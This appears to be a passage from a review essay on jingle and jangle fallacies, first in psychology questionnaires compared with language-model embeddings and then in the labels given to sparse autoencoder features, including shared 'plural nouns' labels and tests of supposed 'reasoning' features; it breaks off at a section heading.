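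The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. Each pair of scales has two similarities, one between their labels and one between their contents. A pair is a candidate jingle if its labels are very similar but its contents are not, and a candidate jangle if its contents are very similar but its labels are not.

Someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. Wulff and Mata reasoned that the collection contains at least 5 constructs, because of the Big Five, and assumed that it contains no more than 100. With 5 constructs of equal size, about one pair in five would belong together, so they treated the least similar 80 percent of pairs as different. With 100 constructs, about one pair in a hundred would belong together, so they treated the most similar 1 percent as the same. These percentages gave the following cutoffs:

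| | Similarity of labels | Similarity of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as the same | above .50 | above .64 |
| Counts as different | below .25 | below .37 |
| Candidate jingle | above .50 | below .37 |
| Candidate jangle | below .25 | above .64 |

Wulff and Mata call the cutoffs arbitrary but principled. However, a percentage cutoff always selects some pairs. The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs, so about 1,050 will be in the top 1 percent even if no two scales are redundant. Other cutoffs changed the number of candidates but not the balance between jingles and jangles. The method is therefore better for choosing which pairs to examine first than for estimating how common the fallacies are.

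### How accurate the comparison is

Wulff and Mata tested the model by using it to predict how strongly people's scores on different scales correlate. For statements the model had not encountered in training, the predicted and actual correlations correlated .63 with each other, and the predictions were off by .12 to .14 on average. For statements in the training data, the correlation was .92, which mostly reflects what the model had already learned. In 79 percent of scales, the model scored the scale's own statements as clearly more similar to one another than to statements from other scales in the same questionnaire, even without having trained on them.

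*Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text* reports that another model, SurveyBot3000, also makes accurate predictions.

Predictions with an average error of .13 are accurate enough to find possible jingle and jangle fallacies, but not to confirm them. In the dispute over grit, the two sides disagreed about how to interpret corrected correlations between .84 and .94. A prediction that could easily be .13 too high or too low would not have helped them.

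Wulff and Mata also predict the strength of a correlation but not its direction. This is sensible for finding redundancy, because a questionnaire and its mirror image measure the same thing. Burnout and engagement, whose possible redundancy Cole and colleagues examined in a 2012 meta-analysis, would be hard to detect using only positive correlations. But ignoring direction also produces unsurprising candidates, as the results for neuroticism suggest.

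### What the search found

The search produced 504 candidates, of which 340 were jingles and 164 were jangles. The counts are approximate, because the paper elsewhere gives a total of 540, and its percentages imply 104 jangles.

Two scales labelled "orderliness" were a candidate jingle. The first includes the item "leave a mess in my room" and the second "dislike routine", and the similarity between their contents was only .30. An untidy person who likes routine would score low on the first and high on the second.

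But pairs like this, in which two questionnaires name the same construct, made up only 5.9 percent of the candidate jingles, or about 20 pairs. The other roughly 320 had different labels that the model scored as close in meaning. For example, "friendliness" and "amiability" had a similarity of .66, but one scale covered irritability ("am often in a bad mood") and the other sociability ("warm up quickly to others"). This is a jingle only if readers treat the two words as synonyms, as some will. A psychologist could reasonably say that the scales have different names because they measure different things.

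The candidate jangles have a more mundane explanation, which is that scales in this collection often use the same statements. The "conscientiousness" scale of one questionnaire shares seven statements with the "organization" scale of another, including "follow a schedule". On average, a candidate pair shared 3.8 of a possible 9.7 statements. A computer could find such pairs without a language model by counting the statements they share.

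Counting shared statements would not have been enough to find the jangles. Another 3,785 pairs shared one to three statements but were not similar enough to count as jangles, and seven candidates shared none. The "happiness" scale of one questionnaire includes "feel comfortable with myself", and the "forcefulness" scale of another includes "am very pleased with myself". Both scales seem to measure self-confidence, though neither is labelled that way. Finding such pairs justifies the method, because a researcher who relied on labels would have had no reason to compare them.

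Neuroticism appeared in 40 candidate jangles and emotional stability in 23, more than any other constructs. Psychologists commonly use "emotional stability" as the name for low neuroticism, so where the model flags these two scales as a pair with different names, the names would not lead a psychologist to think the traits are unrelated.

### Replacing 277 labels with 68

Wulff and Mata then tried to reduce the number of fallacies by relabelling the scales. A clustering program put scales with similar contents into groups. A matching program gave each group one of the existing labels, choosing the combination of labels that best fitted the contents overall. They repeated this for different numbers of groups and counted the fallacies each time:

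| Number of labels | Candidate jingles | Candidate jangles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 (original) | 340 | 164 | 504 |
| 150 | 136 | 18 | 154 |
| 68 | 215 | 13 | 228 |

The total number of fallacies was lowest with 150 labels, but Wulff and Mata preferred 68, which gave only a few dozen more fallacies with fewer than half as many labels. They report that this taxonomy, which has 75 percent fewer labels than the original, has 58 percent fewer fallacies. That is correct if the original total was 540, but if it was 504, the reduction is 55 percent.

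The separate counts of jingles and jangles are more informative than their total. Cutting the list from 150 labels to 68 removed five more jangles but added 79 jingles. With fewer labels, each must cover more kinds of scale, so some are bound to group different things together. Hartman's complaint that work psychologists worry about jangles and neglect jingles applies here too, because the new taxonomy would look nearly perfect if judged only by its 13 remaining jangles.

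The new labels fit the scales' contents better. In the original collection, 244 of the 459 scales had one of the five labels closest to their contents, according to the model's measure of similarity. In the new taxonomy, 375 did. But the program had chosen the new labels to maximise this similarity, using the same model. The improvement shows that the procedure worked as intended, but not whether the 68 groups correspond to real traits. Researchers could test that only against outside criteria.

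The 68 labels should not be taken as an estimate of how many personality constructs exist, either. Wulff and Mata used an upper limit of 100 constructs both to set the cutoffs at the start and to define which solutions counted as parsimonious. They suggest that experts should agree on such limits for each field.

### What wording leaves out

Nearly identical sentences can be about different things. A manager's favourite employee would answer "My manager treats me fairly" very differently from "My manager treats my colleagues fairly". In their later article on the method, Wulff and Mata give the example of a person's feeling of stress and the response of the stress hormone cortisol, which are close in meaning but may be theoretically distinct.

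Averaging a scale's statements discards further information. Suppose one scale has ten statements about being generally well organised, while another has five about tidy rooms and five about meeting deadlines. Their average embeddings could be almost the same, so they would not show that the second scale gives a middling score to someone who is punctual but messy.

Laboratory tasks have no statements to compare. Wulff and Mata acknowledge that most work with language models has covered questionnaires, which are a small part of psychological measurement. One could give a model the instructions for the Stroop task, but "press the key for the colour of the letters" contains nothing about willpower, and the score depends on response times measured in milliseconds. A search based on wording would therefore have missed the weak relation between self-control questionnaires and self-control tasks.

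### Whether correlations between questionnaires are about people or words

A deeper objection concerns the correlations that Wulff and Mata used to test their model. If answers to questionnaires partly reflect the meanings of words, a language model may predict the correlations well even if neither the model nor the questionnaires reveal much about people. *What are we really measuring?* describes a 2014 study in which Arnulf and colleagues applied programs to surveys about organisations. Using only data on which words tend to occur together, the programs reproduced much of the pattern in employees' answers. *What are we really measuring?* concludes that many scales may measure associations between words instead of psychological states.

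That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Someone who has read a lot about human bodies could predict that height and weight are correlated without measuring anybody, and this would be no reason to distrust the measurements. Language contains a lot of accurate information about people. Writers often mention worry and sleeplessness together because worried people sleep badly, so a program trained on text can predict that answers to questions about the two will correlate.

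A program of this kind also cannot predict who will score high. It can predict that people who enjoy parties tend to enjoy meeting strangers, but not whether a particular woman enjoys either. *What are we really measuring?* proposes a provisional rule: suspect a scale if a program trained only on word patterns can reproduce 80 percent of the variance in responses. But without information about the respondents, a program can reproduce only the relations between questions, not the differences between people that psychologists mainly want to measure.

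A weaker version of the objection still holds. People may give similar answers to "I am enthusiastic about my job" and "My job inspires me" because they want to be consistent or think the two sentences mean the same thing. The wording would then partly explain the correlation as well as the similarity of the embeddings, so the two would not be independent evidence of a jangle, and their agreement would count for less than it seems to. They are even less independent in Wulff and Mata's study, because the model was trained on people's answers to questionnaires.

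Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, distinguishes statistical models, which describe relations among data, from measurement, which requires a traceable connection between the numbers and the attribute. A mercury thermometer meets this requirement because physicists can explain how heat moves the mercury. Few questionnaires come with such an explanation, and comparing the wording of their items does not provide one.

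Evidence from outside questionnaires can help. The Acceptance and Action Questionnaire, which is supposed to measure how much people avoid unpleasant feelings, includes the statement "I'm afraid of my feelings". Its scores correlate highly with other questionnaires about distress, but only modestly with measures of what people do to avoid such feelings. This suggests that the label may be wrong, although behavioural measures have problems of their own, as the research on self-control shows. Perseverance and productiveness, by contrast, correlated with people's incomes as well as with each other. The correlations with income were modest, but wording is unlikely to explain most of them.

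### Whether to merge constructs

Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, argue that having a variety of measures helps psychology progress. Measures have to suit the people who take them, so a questionnaire for adults may need different wording for children or for speakers of another language. A result that holds for only one questionnaire is also fragile, and researchers can discover this only by trying another.

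Tests of general mental ability are their best example. Few constructs have as many measures, and the scores agree well. If psychologists had settled on one test a century ago, they could not know today that people who do well on it also do well on others.

This argument depends on researchers comparing their measures. Iliescu and colleagues believe that when measures compete, good ones survive and poor ones disappear. But Anvari and colleagues found no trend towards agreement, and a questionnaire that its author uses once has not competed with others. The argument also supports having many measures more than having many constructs. Twenty tests of mental ability were useful because psychologists had a reason to expect them to agree. If each test had come with its own construct, psychologists might have taken the agreement for coincidence or never looked for it.

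Iliescu and colleagues also defend measures that share a label but rest on different theories. Psychologists disagree about what psychopathy is, for example, so several measures are needed to cover the different views. That is a good reason to keep the measures and to say which view each one represents.

The history of the Big Five supports both sides. Bowling and colleagues describe how psychologists eventually grouped "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence", "self-control" and several other constructs under the name "conscientiousness". The early variety helped researchers find the broad trait, but they then had to merge the constructs.

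Research on aggression at work has added constructs without merging them. Psychologists first studied "interpersonal conflict", and around 2000 they added "incivility", "abusive supervision" and "social undermining", followed by "workplace ostracism". Some of the new names drew attention to real differences. "Abusive supervision" led researchers to compare mistreatment by bosses with mistreatment by colleagues, and "ostracism" led them to study people whom others ignore. But questions about social isolation now appear in measures of at least five of these constructs, and bullying, incivility and conflict have similar correlations with job satisfaction and well-being. Reviewers pointed out this overlap more than a decade ago. Bowling and colleagues note that researchers have done little about it, although factor analysis could show which distinctions to keep.

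Merging constructs can also go too far. Hartman points to "organizational citizenship behavior", which covers helping a colleague, challenging a company's practices and staying cheerful when things are inconvenient. These behaviors may have different causes, and a manager who rewards cheerfulness could easily discourage criticism. A study that recorded only a total score would miss this. Researchers can always add up separate scores later but can't recover them from a total, so when the evidence is unclear, it is safer to discuss the constructs together and keep their data separate.

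Keeping every name has a drawback too, because research on one construct stays hidden from people who search for another. Someone designing a programme to raise engagement may miss decades of studies on job satisfaction. Elson and colleagues and Iliescu and colleagues disagree about how far to standardise measures, but both support an open repository of measures in a form that language models can analyse. A search for "engagement" could then also return satisfaction questionnaires with similar questions, and researchers could give both kinds of questionnaire to the same people before deciding whether to drop either name.

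## One label on 101 features of language models

Psychologists can check a questionnaire's label by reading its questions, but researchers studying a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have only a direction and a record of the texts on which the feature was active, so they rely heavily on its label. Many features can have the same label, however. In one collection of features labelled by hand, 101 are called "plural nouns".

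### How a feature gets a label and a score

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) labelled features by hand. They read the passages that activated a feature most strongly, then switched the feature off to see which words the model became more or less likely to produce next. Someone who finds a feature active on "parents", "managers" and "cars" might label it "plural nouns".

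For larger dictionaries, a language model usually writes the labels. In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), the labelling model compares texts that activated a feature with an equal number that did not, and describes "the concept present in the first set but absent in the second". It then predicts, from this label alone, which new texts activate the feature.

The score for a label measures how accurate these predictions are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, had a model write each label from up to 15 passages, then tested the label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Guessing would give a score of .50, and the labels for one standard type of autoencoder averaged .90. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 passages of each kind and found a much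 lower typical score of .72, with a quarter of the labels below .62.

### Counting the shared labels

Marks and colleagues released their handwritten labels for features of two small language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that the 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and that 593 features (82.1 percent) shared their label with at least one other. The table shows some of the most common labels. A "site" is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3.

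| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

McCann's summary gives 18 layers for "plural nouns", but the paper's own table counts sites, so there may be fewer layers.

The size of the collection is also slightly unclear. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746 rather than 722. McCann does not account for the other 24. They make little difference, because between 79 and 86 percent of features would have a shared label whatever the missing labels were.

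McCann counted two labels as the same only if they matched exactly. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" therefore count as three labels, although they seem to describe the same behaviour. Together they cover 41 features. Treating them as three kinds of feature because their wording differs would be a jangle fallacy, so the collection's labels can lead readers into both jingle and jangle fallacies.

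### How far a label narrows the search

The 722 features share 235 labels, an average of 3.07 features per label, but McCann's list of the 15 most common labels implies that the average feature belongs to a group of about 22 with the same label. The average per label is lower because 129 of the labels belong to a single feature each. Similarly, a school with one class of 90 pupils and nine classes of 10 has an average class size of 18, but the average pupil is in a class of 50, because half the pupils are in the big one.

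McCann also measures sharing in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If $n_a$ features have label $a$ and there are $N$ features in all, the information still missing after someone reads the label is, on average,

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose a dictionary has eight features. Four are labeled "plural nouns", two are labeled "dates", and the other two each have a unique label. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits. Half the time the label leaves four candidates (2 bits still needed), a quarter of the time it leaves two (1 bit), and otherwise it leaves one (0 bits). On average, 1.25 bits are still needed, so the label supplies the other 1.75.

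In McCann's data, the label supplies 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of the total, and leaves 2.85 bits missing. Since 2 to the power 2.85 is 7.2, reading a label cuts the field from 722 candidates to about seven, roughly a hundredfold. The figure of seven is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives large groups less weight than the figure of 22 does.

A fixed set of labels would identify features less precisely in a larger dictionary. 235 labels could supply at most 7.9 bits (log₂ 235) of information about which feature is meant, even if people used them all equally often. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma, and each of the 235 labels would have to cover an average of 314 of those features. In practice, a larger dictionary would also contain new kinds of features, and people would write new labels for them.

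### Whether the shared labels mislead anyone

The figure of 82.1 percent does not describe a typical dictionary, because Marks and colleagues did not choose features at random. They were studying how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The parents", "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like", and they selected the features that most influenced that choice. Many of those features naturally respond to plural nouns, so labels probably repeat more often in this collection than in a whole dictionary.

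The labels also had a limited purpose. According to the documentation released with *Sparse Feature Circuits*, their main use is in the program that draws diagrams of the results. Marks and colleagues kept one such diagram, for Pythia, to 86 parts so that they could label everything by hand. It shows one group of features detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and another group promoting the matching verb. A shared label suits a diagram like this because the conclusion is about the groups rather than any one feature.

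Marks and colleagues also used their judgements about features in a test. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time. The researchers inspected the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. The match with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance, and the match with profession rose to 88.5 percent. Ten features that all promote the word "she" could share a label without affecting this test, because all ten needed to be switched off.

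McCann replies that features at different layers must be distinct parts of the model, because each layer has its own dictionary. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear at two or more layers. But layers pass information on to later layers, so separate dictionaries may pick up the same signal. McCann accepts that some of the label sharing may therefore be harmless.

Recurrence across layers can explain only part of the sharing, though. If a single plural-noun signal appeared once at each of the 18 sites, it would account for 18 features, leaving 83. (If McCann counted the same position in the two models as one site, it could account for 36, leaving 65.) The annotators also described various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, which suggests real differences between them. However, only 70 of the 722 features have a note,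 so even if every note made its feature unique, more than 60 percent of the features would still share a label.

Many of the 101 features are therefore probably different from one another, but a shared label becomes a jingle fallacy only when someone infers from it that the features are the same. Suppose one team switches off a "plural nouns" feature and the model starts choosing the wrong verbs. Another team switches off a different "plural nouns" feature, sees no change, and reports that the first result did not replicate, even though it tested a different feature. McCann warns against sentences of the form "the model uses a plural-nouns feature to do X", which don't specify which of the 101 features is meant, but does not identify a published study that made this mistake. Giving the feature's number, layer and dictionary along with its label would prevent it.

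### Why the usual score misses shared labels

A label can score high even if it fits more than one feature. Suppose one feature is active on passages about chess openings and another on passages about chess endgames, and both are labeled "chess". The test for the first feature uses 50 passages about openings and 50 random passages. Hardly any of the random passages mention chess, so a model given only the label will classify nearly all 100 correctly. The label will do equally well on the second feature's test. The first test would show that the label is too broad only if the random passages happened to include several about endgames.

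McCann proves the narrower claim that two features with the same label must have equal scores if they are active on exactly the same test passages. This follows directly from how the score works, and the same label may well be right for two features that behave so similarly. The chess example is more worrying because the features differ, yet both labels score well.

In psychologists' terms, the usual score lacks the most useful kind of discriminant evidence, which would come from testing a label against similar features.

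McCann's proposed "discrimination score" compares each feature with its closest neighbours. These are the features active on the most similar sets of texts according to the Jaccard index, which Fried used to compare depression scales. For each neighbour $g$, the test uses pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other, $t^-$, activates the neighbour but not the feature. A language model reads the feature's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. With $k$ neighbours, and $J$ for the model's estimate, the score is

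$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

For the openings feature, the label "chess" gives the model no reason to prefer a passage about openings to one about endgames, so the score should be about .50. The label "chess openings" should score close to 1. (As written, the formula counts a tie as a failure, so a model that gave both passages exactly the same estimate would score 0. Counting ties as half would fix this.)

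The test should be practical to run. With McCann's suggested eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the model has to judge 64 texts. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score, but the ordinary test used by Korznikov and colleagues already involves 100 texts.

A feature could have a low discrimination score even if its label is accurate. If the same signal appears at two layers, a feature's closest neighbour may be a near copy of it. Few texts would activate one and not the other, and those few might differ only by chance, so even a perfect description could score about .50. Comparing features only within one layer would remove some of these cases.

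McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. This would reduce a score of .95 for "plural nouns" to less than .01. The penalty is too crude, because it treats an accurate description as worthless and disappears if someone rewords the label as "nouns in the plural". McCann has not yet tried either remedy on a set of automated labels.

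### Labels written by language models

McCann expects automated labels to repeat more than handwritten ones, but did not measure this. The nearest evidence is in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They took 2,000 features from a single layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so recurrence across layers could not affect the result. For every pair of features, they calculated how similar the two directions were and used embeddings to calculate how similar the two labels were. Among the tenth of pairs with the least similar directions, they then counted the share whose labels were in the most similar tenth. If labels were unrelated to directions, that share would be 10 percent.

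The researchers compared three sets of labels: two from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and one from their own system, SAEExplainer. A separate test on 300 features measured how well the labels worked as instructions. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature to more than half its recorded maximum.

| Source of the labels | Dissimilar pairs with very similar labels | Sentences that activated the feature |
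|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.9% | 33.9% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7% | 55.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 3.7% | 58.4% |

The default labels did worse than labels unrelated to the directions would have. One possible reason is that the least similar directions include opposite ones, and opposites often concern the same subject, as burnout and engagement do. But this cannot explain why the other two sets of labels did so much better, because all three sets describe the same features. The default labels are vaguer. They describe one feature as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer's labels for the same features mention page styling in HTML and CSS, and code that fills or migrates a database.

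These percentages cannot be compared with McCann's 82.1 percent, which counts identical labels. They show, however, that the amount of overlap depends heavily on who or what writes the labels, and that an automated labeller can produce specific labels.

SAEExplainer's training made its labels more specific, whereas McCann predicts that a labelling model under pressure to score well will produce generic ones. McCann may be right about the usual score, but SAEExplainer was rewarded for labels from which another model could write texts that strongly activated the feature, and broad labels do badly at this. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the default label mentions web development and programming instructions, and a sentence written from it, about an HTML template, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from that label activated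 the feature more strongly than any recorded passage.

More specific labels are often better. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although it consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever". But a label can be too narrow if it covers only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. When He and colleagues let their system choose from more candidate labels during training, the labels became better instructions for activating the features but worse descriptions of how the features affect the model's output.

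It is easy to make every label unique without making the labels accurate. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a program to label the 512 neurons in one layer of an image-recognition network. When each label could contain only one concept from a fixed list, the average label applied to 2.61 neurons, and "pool table" applied to 15. When a label could combine three concepts, as in "water OR river AND NOT blue", 97 percent of the labels were unique. With up to ten concepts, all of them were. The longer labels also fitted the neurons better, but the average overlap between the image regions a label described and the regions that activated the neuron rose only from .059 to .099 on the Jaccard index.

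### Good scores for nearly random directions

A label may describe a feature accurately even if the feature tells us little about the model. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point produces a partly different set of features. Paulo and Belrose found that features that recurred across runs had better label scores on average, but many features that appeared in only one run also scored well.

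Labels for unstable features, which do not recur, often use stock wording. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) considered only labels that scored above .7. Among these, "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 percent, respectively. A language model could partly tell which features were stable from the labels alone, so the labels contain some information that their scores do not reflect.

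Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores more directly by preventing autoencoders from learning properly. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point (a cosine of at least .8). If high label scores showed that an autoencoder had discovered the model's real components, this version should have scored much worse than a normal one. Its labels averaged .88 (.87 in the paper's summary), compared with .90 for normal training. The restricted autoencoders' labels also sounded sensible, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

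A restricted feature could still learn a great deal. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about .02. A cosine limit of .8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to bring it to a cosine of about .6 with almost any other direction. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and two other standard measures of quality changed little, but that comparison did not include label scores.

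The restricted autoencoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes, so a label about kindness may be correct. In another version, Korznikov and colleagues gave fixed random values to the part of the autoencoder that determines when features are active, so the autoencoder learned only the thresholds and the directions. Only about 30 percent of those features had label scores above .7. Label scores are therefore somewhat sensitive to learning, but given the .88, a high average is weak evidence that the features are real parts of the model.

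Nobody has a list of a real language model's components to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known components. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, some components were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the components, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Tom Swift's factors likewise summarised the metal boxes well without matching their dimensions. Even if someone wrote an accurate and unique label for every feature in one of the three weaker dictionaries, more than nine tenths of the 3,200 components would still have no label.

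## Features and probes that respond to something other than their label

A label can be unique to one feature, score well, and still name something the feature does not respond to. The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a similar mistake in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which McDermott called wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009) explains in a blog post that such a name describes what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

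*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's remedy for misleading names, which is to give a program's main loop a meaningless name, "G0034", and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The wiki page *General Problem Solver* quotes another example, a puzzle-solving program with that grand name. McDermott would have preferred an accurate name that excited nobody, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

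Features of a sparse autoencoder start out with the kind of name McDermott recommended, such as "feature 163". The risk of a jingle fallacy begins when someone adds a label like "reasoning". Readers know what reasoning is in people, and may assume that feature 163 detects the same thing, or even that the model uses it to reason. The label is at least based on texts that activate the feature, whereas McDermott's programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. But those texts usually have several things in common, and the label describes only one of them.

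### How researchers choose "reasoning" features

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. Several research groups have looked for the features behind this ability by comparing a model's activity on these step-by-step texts with its activity on ordinary texts. They call a feature a reasoning feature if it is much more active on the step-by-step texts. But those texts also contain more of certain words, such as "wait", "therefore" and "let", so a feature that responds only to these words could get the same label.

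Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether features chosen this way are really reasoning features. (The conference version is titled *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) They set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on text that doesn't. It must not become active merely because a text contains phrases common in written reasoning. And its activity must stay about the same when someone paraphrases the reasoning without changing the logic.

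To find candidate features, they took 1,000 step-by-step texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens (words or word fragments), and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their standard deviation, and kept the 100 features with the largest values. The main results cover three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of a DeepSeek model. Each layer has two lists of candidates, one from hard mathematics problems and one from general questions, which makes 14 combinations. Tests on three older models bring the total to 22.

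The candidates' average d ranged from .68 to 1.04 across the 14 combinations. If activations were normally distributed, such a feature would activate more strongly on a random step-by-step text than on a random web text 68 to 77 percent of the time. The typical candidate was therefore a mediocre detector even before any attempt to fool it.

In the Gemma models, a layer's 100 candidates from mathematics and its 100 from general questions also shared only 11 to 32 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the lists are related, but features that track reasoning in general should have appeared on both. Perhaps reasoning about algebra and reasoning about customer service activate different features, in which case "reasoning" is too broad a label for either set.

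### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues next found the words that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into web texts, usually three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by the way that raised its activation most. The table gives the results for the 14 main combinations, with averages calculated from the paper's counts.

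| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Features per 100, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | .8 or more | 44 | 23–66 |
| Medium | .5 to .8 | 12 | 6–16 |
| Small | .2 to .5 | 18 | 14–25 |
| Negligible | below .2 | 26 | 10–55 |

The paper's summary reports that 45 to 90 percent of the candidates became active after the insertion. This figure includes small effects, and a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation is hardly enough to call a feature active. Between 23 and 66 percent of candidates showed large effects, which is still a lot for features that are supposed to detect reasoning.

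The most resistant combination was layer 22 of the larger Gemma model with mathematics problems. Even there, the inserted words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, closing 94 percent of the gap to the 558 measured on real reasoning. A few very active features probably dominate that average, because the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on real reasoning.

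Each text's score was the feature's highest activation at any point, so one word could raise the score of a whole text. Ma and colleagues had used the same score to choose the candidate features, which may have favoured features that respond strongly to single words over features that are moderately active throughout an argument.

Sensitivity to cue words also doesn't prove that a feature doesn't respond to reasoning. A person skimming a newspaper for arguments would pay more attention to a paragraph containing "therefore". To show that a feature responds only to the cue, researchers must also remove the cue, keep the reasoning, and check whether the feature stops activating. Ma and colleagues did this only for features that had passed the insertion test.

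### Searching for counterexamples

They took up to 20 of those features from each combination, 248 in all, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini received the words and passages that activated a feature most and proposed a pattern that might explain the activation. It then wrote texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and rewrote passages of reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the original passages. A rewritten passage counted if activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

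None of the 248 features passed. In 236 cases, Gemini concluded with high confidence that the feature responded to something other than reasoning.

Feature 163 in the smaller Gemma model is a typical case. It was active on passages such as "Then, I needed to describe how attention mechanisms address this", and on advice that tourists "first need to traverse the dense jungle path" to reach a ruined temple. In Gemini's analysis, the feature responds to a grammatical pattern, "to" plus a verb, followed by words like "first", "then" and "must". Feature 13118 responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions, including those for packing china and ironing shirts. It did not respond to a rewritten calculation of the time from half past ten to noon.

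Some of these verdicts depend on what counts as reasoning. Working out that the plates need separate wrapping and that the cups should come first is planning, which many people would call a form of reasoning. Some of the rewritten passages are also doubtful counterexamples. One is about how patterns like powers of ten make it simpler to multiply large numbers, but it contains no multiplication, so a feature for reasoning might reasonably stay inactive. The clock calculation is a better counterexample because it includes all the steps.

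The search was also a strict test. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, so a feature that responded correctly 47 times out of 50 could still fail. But in the paper's statistics for 153 features, three quarters of the searches finished within 10 attempts at each kind. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how many good labels it rejects.

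### Why sparse autoencoders may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such results. The word "wait" looks much the same every time, so one item of the dictionary can represent it, whereas a step of reasoning can take countless forms. In their simplified model, the penalty $\lambda$ for using many items at once turns a strength of $x$ along a direction into

$$z = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\left(|x| - \lambda/2,\; 0\right)$$

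which weakens every item by the same amount and removes the weakest completely.

For example, suppose the cue has a strength of 1 along one direction, and the varied part of the reasoning has the same energy (sum of squared strengths) scattered at random over 100 other directions, so its typical strength along each is 0.1. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7. Nearly all of the other 100 strengths fall below 0.3 and become zero, and less than 0.1 percent of their combined energy remains.

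The calculation assumes that the varied part has no stable direction. If a model had one direction that was active whenever it revised its reasoning, however it worded the revision, an autoencoder could represent that direction as efficiently as it represents "wait". The calculation therefore explains how cue words could dominate a dictionary, but it is not evidence that reasoning has no stable direction.

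More recent work suggests that the failure comes partly from training autoencoders on one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained them instead on Qwen3.5-9B's activity averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then looked for features that detect backtracking, which means giving up one approach and trying another. A feature that responds only to the word "wait" would miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and wrongly flag "Please wait by the entrance." On backtracking passages with the cue words removed, the best passage-level feature detected 66 percent, while features from two token-level methods detected less than 5 percent. "Backtracking" is therefore a far better label for the passage-level feature than for the others, though still an imperfect one.

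### Making the features stronger

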